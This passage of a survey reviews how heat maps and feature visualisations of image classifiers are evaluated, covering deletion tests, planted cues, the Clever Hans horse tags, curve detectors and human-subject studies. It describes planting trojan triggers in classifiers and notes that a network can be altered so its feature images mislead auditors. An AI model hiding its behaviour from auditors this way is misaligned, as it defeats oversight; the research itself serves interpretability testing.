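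When the network isn't retrained, the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and found that the methods' ranking changed greatly with the fill-in, such as a single colour, noise or a local average. The problem appears even in a network that just adds up weighted pixels. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the pixels are 0.1 and 1. Setting each pixel to zero changes the score by 0.3 and 1, so the second pixel seems more important. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by an average of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first pixel seems more important. Picard and colleagues proved that, in such a network, the zero fill-in favours integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion, while the noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

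Insertion rankings were more consistent because of a flaw in the test. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike natural ones, so the test mostly measures how quickly adding pixels in the map's order produces an image of a kind familiar to the network.

They propose a fill-in made with MACO, a feature visualisation method. It is an image synthesised to leave the activations in the network's second-to-last layer at zero, so that it contains as little evidence as possible for any class. Of the fill-ins they tried, it gave the best compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead proposes matching the training images to the altered test images, without training a new network for every attribution method.

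### How the methods rank now

Recent benchmarks don't agree on a best method. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares its own new method with older ones on ten tests of faithfulness. These are some of the results for one ImageNet classifier:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Mean rank over ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.572 | 0.240 | 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.845 | 0.360 | 6.5 |
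| Guided backpropagation | 0.853 | 0.365 | 6.5 |
| LIME | 0.841 | 0.364 | 8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.353 | 0.270 | 8.2 |
| Gradient | 0.528 | 0.434 | 11.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.531 | 0.551 | 12.3 |

LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the photograph and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Grad-CAM has the second-best deletion score in the table and the worst insertion score. Guided backpropagation, which failed the weight test, ties with occlusion, while the plain gradient, which passed, is near the bottom. Occlusion may have an advantage because several of the tests also cover parts of the photograph.

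*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that, on the smaller network ResNet-18, LRP and RISE best balanced faithfulness, correct location and resistance to small changes in the image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred fill-ins, which should make them depend less on any one fill-in. It reports that its method matches or beats the best existing ones, but it tested vision transformers, so the ranking may not hold for convolutional networks. New methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

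Better experiments may not produce a single ranking of explanations, because "faithful" has several meanings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how different definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, *sufficiency* means that the highlighted part alone preserves the output, while *comprehensiveness* means that removing it changes the output. Suppose a photograph shows two Labradors and the map highlights one of them. If either dog alone is enough for the network to produce the label, the map is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the other dog remains when the highlighted one is removed. The right definition depends on what the reader wants to know.

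### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know which parts of an image a network relies on, so they can't easily check its heat maps. If they add a cue to the images and train the network to rely on it, they know what a correct map should highlight.

Casper, Li and colleagues (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023) planted *trojans*, hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. They pasted small pictures into a few training photographs at random places and changed the labels. Afterwards, a ResNet-50 classified photographs with an added smiley face as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods on photographs containing triggers and measured how well each heat map correlated with the trigger's exact area.

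On both the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a few others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. Even so, the task was easier than real debugging, because the researchers supplied images that contained the trigger.

However, the scoring can penalise correct maps. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a map that highlights only the eyes will correlate poorly with the whole patch. The triggers also suited occlusion because they were compact and fairly large. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together. Their list of methods does not include plain Grad-CAM.

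Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether a map would alert someone who doesn't suspect a problem. In one experiment they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also trained networks without this flaw, then showed both kinds of network images with the tag. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

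| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dog photographs, the gradient maps match the ideal map better when the network ignores the tag. The tag's sharp edges may be part of the reason, since gradients tend to follow edges. A highlighted tag is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

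Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without it, where a map can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of such images gave no clear sign of the problem. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods performed poorly, even on images that contained the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal a cue the user doesn't know about. It measures this with a score that applies to different kinds of explanation. But even if a map contains traces of such a cue, a person still has to notice them.

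### The copyright tag on the horses

The best evidence for heat maps comes from cases where they revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on *Fisher vectors*, which summarise the small visual details of an image as a long list of statistics.

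LRP's map for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while its map for the other classifier highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, where a line of text named the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked these tags for many years.

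Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the maps by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's response to horses but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This edit is much stronger evidence than the map alone, but they might not have thought to try it without the map.

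The neural network also had a flaw, which was harder to find. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph with a border. For aeroplanes this border was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the style of the border strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when a program that groups similar heat maps showed that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes.

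Heat maps worked well for the tag because it was small, away from the horse, and easy to recognise. The tag was also easy to cut out or paste into another picture. The blue border was also in a known place, but a viewer could easily mistake it for sky.

Many cues are in the same part of the image as the object itself. If a classifier recognised horses only by their brown colour, an accurate map would highlight the horse, as would an accurate map for a classifier that recognised the horse's shape. Most viewers would find both maps reassuring, although the first classifier would fail on a white horse and might call a brown cow a horse. The same is true of a texture such as fur. Recolouring the horse or smoothing its coat would expose the difference, but viewers would have no reason to try either from looking at the map.

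## Testing whether synthesised images match behaviour on natural images

A feature image might help tell the two horse classifiers apart. If a filter responds only to brown, its image may be little more than a brown texture, whereas the image for a filter that responds to a horse's shape should show legs or a neck. This comparison works only if each filter responds to the same things in photographs as in synthesised images. Researchers have checked this in great detail for one small family of units, and more broadly by comparing how a network processes the two kinds of image.

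### Curve detectors

The best confirmed case is a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that images synthesised for these units always showed curves, facing a different way for each unit. The curves appeared even with the diversity term, which suggested that none of the units responds about equally to several unrelated things.

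A unit could still respond strongly to curves and weakly to something else, and an image optimised for the strongest activation wouldn't show the weaker response. The team therefore argued that there is "no substitute to simply looking at how it actually responds" to photographs. They did this for unit 379 using its value before the ReLU, which also shows how far the unit was from firing. This value was positive in only 11% of cases.

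| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The groups matched different ranges of activation well, but some images in which he had seen no curve still activated the unit.

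To find out why, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379. Because the layers are adjacent, each product is that activation's exact contribution to the unit. An image synthesised from these contributions often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. The same method showed that the unit responded to curves in photographs of clocks, which were among its strongest examples, rather than to the clocks themselves. But this evidence isn't fully independent of feature visualisation. The unit's main inputs are detectors of lines and simpler curves, so an image synthesised from them would probably contain lines or curves anyway.

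Strong activations are rare, so weak ones might matter more in total. To estimate how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's average, the researchers multiplied it by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 in 0.1% of cases adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation of 10 in 5% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but it could also include a weak response to something else.

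Photographs differ in many ways at once, so the team also drew curves and varied their angle and curvature separately. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour made little difference. As a curve turned away from a unit's preferred angle, the activation fell. When the researchers rotated photographs, the next unit in the family became active as the first unit's activation fell.

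Straight edges at the right angle also caused a partial response, so the units might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and rounded them in stages. The strongest response increased with each stage, as it should for a curve detector. The units were also fragile, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

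The drawings can mislead too. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had a confusing response at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

The curve detectors are close enough to the input for researchers to examine how the network computes them. *Zoom In* describes the five-by-five grid of weights that connects a simple curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit responds most when the simple detector fires at several points along that curve. Units in the following layer use the curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect if the detectors respond to curves.

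In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network, setting its weights by hand according to their explanation of the algorithm. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, over a range of radii and angles. A seriously mistaken explanation would have been unlikely to produce this match. But the comparison used only drawn curves, so it could not show whether the units also respond to something else in photographs.

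Inspecting the weights leaves a similar gap. *Zoom In* found no sign of a second cause of activation, but it left the role of many smaller weights unexplained. It concluded that any other stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. This modest conclusion rests on much more than the feature images, which alone could have supported only the claim about the strongest activations.

### The missing angles and the continuous curve

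The original family of curve detectors left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. Sparse-autoencoder directions fill several of these gaps, and Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves. She also sampled photographs for each direction from ten equal bands between zero and the highest activation, because the strongest examples alone can suggest a false meaning.

Her autoencoder also refined descriptions that had seemed adequate. For example, unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both with the same orientation.

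*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the units and the autoencoder's directions are fragments of a single feature. Its method is like a sparse autoencoder, but it gives each feature a block of several directions instead of one. One block of up to 16 directions was active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve rotated through a full circle, the block's contribution to the layer's activations traced a closed loop.

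This loop is a sum of simpler cycles. The first repeats once per full turn, the second twice and the third three times. They account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. The second cycle has the same value for a curve and that curve turned by 180 degrees. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) uses this cycle to explain why some families of curve units repeat every 180 degrees.

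The feature images of the ten units correctly showed curves at ten angles. But they also made the units look like ten separate features, when the network may represent one feature whose angle varies continuously. Checking each unit against photographs would not have corrected this impression, because individual units may be the wrong thing to explain.

### Comparing paths through the network

Curve detectors are only a few layers from the input, but a class score is much further away, and a synthesised image could raise it in a way photographs never do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a synthesised cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

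They randomly chose ten ImageNet classes, synthesised ten images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the activations for each of two images by size and measures how well the two orders agree. They then placed the result on a scale:

score = (s(synthesised) − s(different)) / (s(same) − s(different))

Here s(synthesised) is the average correlation between synthesised images and photographs of the same class, s(same) is the average correlation between two photographs of one class, and s(different) is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 means the synthesised image is as similar to a photograph of its class as another photograph of that class is, and a score of 0 means it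 is no more similar than a photograph of a different class.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most of the network, a synthesised cat's activations were about as different from a photographed cat's as a pizza's were. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

One possible reason is that synthesised images look unlike the training photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two ends of the scale with photographs from other collections, including one that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still produced much more similar activations than synthesised images did. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though synthesised images may differ more from the training photographs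 than any of these collections do.

### What a low score implies

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature images do not explain how networks process natural images. The result undermines one common use of these images. A reader who sees ears and whiskers in the image for "cat" can't assume that the classifier used the same intermediate features to recognise a particular cat, because the image shows one way to raise the class score and a photograph may raise it differently.

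The result counts less against the claim that an optimised image isolates a cause. Photographs of one class share features that may not affect the class score, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, but that also make their activations similar. An image containing only the causes would lack these features, so its similarity score should be below 1. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as colours but expect more agreement in the layers that respond to parts of objects. Isolation alone doesn't easily explain a similarity score near 0 in those layers, because a cat's ears should activate an ear detector with or without a sofa in the background.

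The test's sensitivity to position may explain part of this result, because the correlation compares all of a layer's activations position by position. Suppose an ear filter's activations in three cells are 5, 0 and 0 for a photograph and 0, 0 and 5 for a synthesised image. The maximum and average are the same for both images, but the rank correlation is −0.5. Ears also appear in different places in different photographs, which lowers both ends of the scale, but they rarely fill the whole picture as they often do in synthesised images. Comparing one pooled value per filter would show whether the two kinds of image activate different filters or the same filters in different places.

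The rise in the last third is also only weak evidence for the images. The search maximises the class score, so activations in layers close to that score should become more like those for real members of the class, whatever happened in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues likewise caution that similar activations in late layers may have arisen in different ways.

A high score wouldn't prove that a synthesised image is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass. A realistic synthesised image of cows on grass would pass the test, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. An image of grass alone would be a better explanation, but its activations would probably be less similar to those for the photographs, so the test can favour the more misleading image.

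The main experiment covered only class images made with the 2017 method in one network, so it doesn't overturn the evidence for the curve detectors, which came from photographs, drawings and weights. Newer methods may also score higher. VITAL matches the activations of real photographs in several layers. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and reports that the network processes the resulting images along a path similar to that of natural images. Some of that similarity may come from the starting photograph.

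### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also recommend applying their test to every new method and always combining feature images with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset. They are partly concerned about deliberate deception, because someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature images mislead while its accuracy on photographs hardly changes. Their paper also includes theorems about what the most activating image can reveal in principle.

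Olah and his co-authors had already recommended using photographs alongside synthesised images. *Feature Visualization* states that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and *Zoom In* says that photographs show how a unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else.

The two groups therefore agree on the method but disagree about how much it proves. *Zoom In* calls the combination "already quite a strong argument" about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even the combination may be unreliable, because someone can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. This objection is serious when a company wants to hide something from an auditor, but less so when researchers study a network they trained themselves.

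The history of the curve detectors supports the more cautious advice for such researchers, even though the first impression proved right. The feature images suggested a specific hypothesis, which became credible because it passed tests that could have refuted it. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the family at first glance, but they spent months studying it after expecting to need a week. Few units will ever receive that much attention, which makes automatic tests attractive.

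### Verifying descriptions with generated images

Several programs now write descriptions of units from the photographs that activate them most. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test of whether the description is right. Their method, SIEVE, has four steps:

1. Keep only units that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most. The measure is the ratio of the 99th percentile of a unit's activations to the median.
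2. Crop the 20 most activating photographs to the area where the unit responds most, and group similar crops.
3. Use CLIP to choose the best-matching descriptions for each group from a prepared list.
4. Give each description to a text-to-image model, and run the generated pictures through the classifier.

The *activation rate* is the share of generated pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs do. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the photographs alone had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 98% for the coat but only 26% for the beards, so the second description was probably wrong.

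On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. However, Ji and colleagues discard every description with a below-average rate and then average the rest. With rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, for example, this would raise the average from 55% to 85% without making any description more accurate. Without the verification step, SIEVE's average was 73%, which is still higher than 58%, but SIEVE also excludes units with no clear preference.

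The test also depends on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which the generator reproduces poorly, SIEVE's average rate fell to 75%. A generator may also add things the description doesn't mention, such as ears and whiskers for the prompt "cat's eyes", and these could activate the unit. The drawn curves were a more precise test because the researchers could change one property at a time and see which similar curves failed to activate a unit.

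*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a similar test for descriptions of visual neurons in monkeys and controls for some of these accidental effects. It shifts, rotates and rescales both the generated images and randomly chosen photographs unrelated to the description. If the random photographs caused equally strong responses, the responses to the generated images would not support the description. It also tests descriptions of what suppresses a neuron by checking whether the generated images produce unusually low activity.

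Even a correct description doesn't show whether the classifier uses the unit. Ji and colleagues tested this for unit 39 of the ResNet-50, whose heat map marked a cat's eyes. Removing the unit lowered accuracy mainly for cats and related animals, so the classifier uses it to recognise them. But the same drop could have occurred if the unit responded to the fur around the eyes.

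## What human viewers learn from each kind of explanation

A correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't understand it, so several research groups have shown people heat maps or feature images and tested whether they could then predict what the network would do. A viewer who fails such a test may have seen a wrong explanation, or a correct one that left out information needed for the prediction.

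### Learning to predict a classifier from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without heat maps, which might have given the answers away. Each task had two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

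In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round:

| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
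|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The uninformative map marks whatever stands out visually in a photograph, regardless of the classifier. It brought no clear benefit, so the other maps didn't help merely by making people look harder. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

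Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. A viewer who sees snow highlighted can name the evidence at once. If the highlights for two kinds of fox fall on similar-looking parts, the viewer still has to work out which property of those parts separates the classes. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

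The maps with the best deletion scores were not the most useful to people, and maps with better scores may even have been slightly less useful. A method can therefore do well when researchers remove the highlighted pixels and still teach people little.

An earlier test was even less favourable to heat maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a method for testing named concepts, describes networks for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. It reports that 50 people who judged this from heat maps were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

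### Deciding whether to believe a prediction

People who work with a classifier often want to know whether a particular answer is correct. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether heat maps help people judge this. They used photographs of birds because few people can identify the species. They also hid the class names, and each study had 50 participants.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heat map and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four heat maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the correct class. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

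| | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Believed the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Chose the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Chose the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps believed two thirds of the network's wrong predictions. Given four maps, they usually identified the correct class when the network had predicted it, but did no better than chance when the network was wrong. When asked which class the network had predicted, they answered correctly for 53.6% of its wrong predictions. The maps thus gave participants some help in identifying the network's prediction, but little in judging whether it was correct.

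The BagNet result is more surprising because a BagNet's heat maps are almost exact, and a viewer only has to find the reddest of the four maps to identify the network's choice. Participants identified it correctly for 50.4% of the correct predictions and 30.0% of the wrong ones. Knowing exactly where the evidence is doesn't help much if the maps for different classes look alike.

Participants still valued the explanations. They would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

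Heat maps can also make decisions worse. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people used them to help classify ImageNet photographs and 120 breeds of dog. On the dog breeds, people and the classifier together did worse than the classifier alone. Maps that located the object more accurately did not reliably improve the team's performance.

The wider literature doesn't show that any one method works best for people. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, lists many studies in which the choice of method made no difference. It also describes a test of bias detection in which Grad-CAM helped but participants given integrated gradients performed at chance. The benefit can depend on the task and the type of image as well as the method.

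### Feature images compared with photographs

Feature images might show viewers what to look for, if heat maps do not. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on filters of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant saw nine images that activate a filter strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the filter strongly.

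Ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and close to 50% without any reference images. With real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and filters chosen for being easy to interpret were hardly easier than random ones.

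One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but a viewer can pass the test without knowing whether a filter responds to a bird or to the branch it is sitting on, as long as the new photograph shows both.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs, people scored around 80% for every network. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks that had them; there were none for the two vision transformers. People did no better with larger networks or networks trained on larger datasets, and they did slightly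 worse with the newest architectures than with GoogLeNet.

The synthesised images may have been harder to read than necessary, since the diversity term can add unrelated details. For each unit, the researchers used the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as the best photograph did.

They also made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones slightly closer to the middle of the unit's range. The strongly activating photograph, for example, came from the 99th percentile. The reference images stayed the same. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthesised images fell almost to chance. The viewers had learned to recognise the strongest cases but could say little about how the unit responded to more ordinary images.

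### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Synthesised images are meant to isolate causes, so a fairer test would ask viewers about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1. They made two copies of each and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

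The experiment had five groups, each with 50 online participants:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66% to 67% |

Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, regardless of the unit, gave the right answer 63% of the time.

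Synthesised images had no clear advantage here, which suggests that photographs had not misled people about the cause. However, every kind of reference image raised the score by only 6 or 7 points, so the test could show only small differences between methods. A large square also can't separate causes that lie close together, such as a dog's eye and the fur around it.

Newer feature images may be easier to understand. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to rate images made with their own method, VITAL, and with older methods. The volunteers rated how well an image matched a class name, and how well an image of a hidden unit matched the photograph patches that activate it most. VITAL received far more high ratings in both tasks. The volunteers also described class images in their own words, without seeing the class name. The median textual similarity between these descriptions and the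 correct names was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

A second study, with 42 participants, used multiple-choice questions about a ResNet-50:

| Method | Correct for classes | Correct for hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion also matches statistics of real images, but it works only for classes. The differences between methods are small in absolute terms. If each participant judged one class image per method, as the percentages suggest, MACO's 92.9% means three answers were wrong.

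The design of the hidden-unit ratings also favours VITAL, because VITAL builds each image to match the activations of such photograph patches. The study compared synthesised images only with each other, so it doesn't show whether viewers learn more from VITAL's images than from the photographs they imitate.

### What viewers score without the useful images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, May 2026) found a flaw in the test with two photographs. A viewer who sees the images that activate a unit least can rule out an answer without knowing what the unit responds to. If those images show corn, for example, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, the other is probably correct.

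To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Viewers can learn almost nothing from these images about what the unit responds to, so those who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6%. Both scores were significantly above chance.

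The earlier scores were therefore too high, and by different amounts for different networks. In the study of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the points available above the baseline, which gives about 57% for both networks (23 of 40 and 26.4 of 46.4). It is safer to conclude that the old scores can't be used to rank the two networks.

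The same shortcut could explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthesised images, since corn is easier to recognise in a photograph than in a synthesised image. Three participants in the first experiments mentioned that the least activating images played an important role in their decisions. But the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage, because viewers still scored higher with a photograph (73%) than with a synthesised image (64%) when Borowski and colleagues showed them only one strongly activating image.

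### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks in which viewers can't find the answer by ruling out the wrong one. In one, the viewer clicks where a feature should appear in a new photograph. In the other, the viewer describes the feature in a short sentence. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The features came from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and can be used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a late layer of each network and tested the autoencoder's directions instead of single units. They chose 559 photographs of different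 kinds of things and took the three directions that contributed most to each network's classification of each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different directions per network.

For every direction, viewers saw an image synthesised with MACO, the nine photographs that activate the direction strongly, and a RISE heat map of each photograph. Because viewers always saw all three together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

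To score a click, the researchers looked up its value in the RISE map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than this, and m the same share for the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and otherwise s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)

If the average value is higher than 70% of the pixel values and the clicked pixel's value is higher than 85% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30, or 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

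They scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches small crops of the nine photographs according to CLIP, where descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the median scores, with the clicks as percentages, and the average confidence in the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5:

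| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People found the features of all four foundation models harder to locate and describe than those of ViT-B, which is the same size. How well a network classified photographs or outlined objects didn't predict how well people understood its features. People's confidence was also misleading, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement.

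Networks whose features were easy to locate also tended to have features that were easy to describe. Across the six networks, click scores correlated with plausibility (0.84) and agreement (0.82), and the two description scores correlated with each other (0.80). Within a single network, though, some features were easy to locate but hard to describe, and others were the reverse.

The click scores depend on RISE locating the feature correctly. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The scoring also doesn't correct for viewers who simply click on the main object, who could score well whenever the feature is part of that object.

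### Why a small highlighted area may help

Features were easier to interpret in networks where they were more *focal*, meaning that their heat maps concentrated on a small part of the photograph. Colin and colleagues measured this with

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

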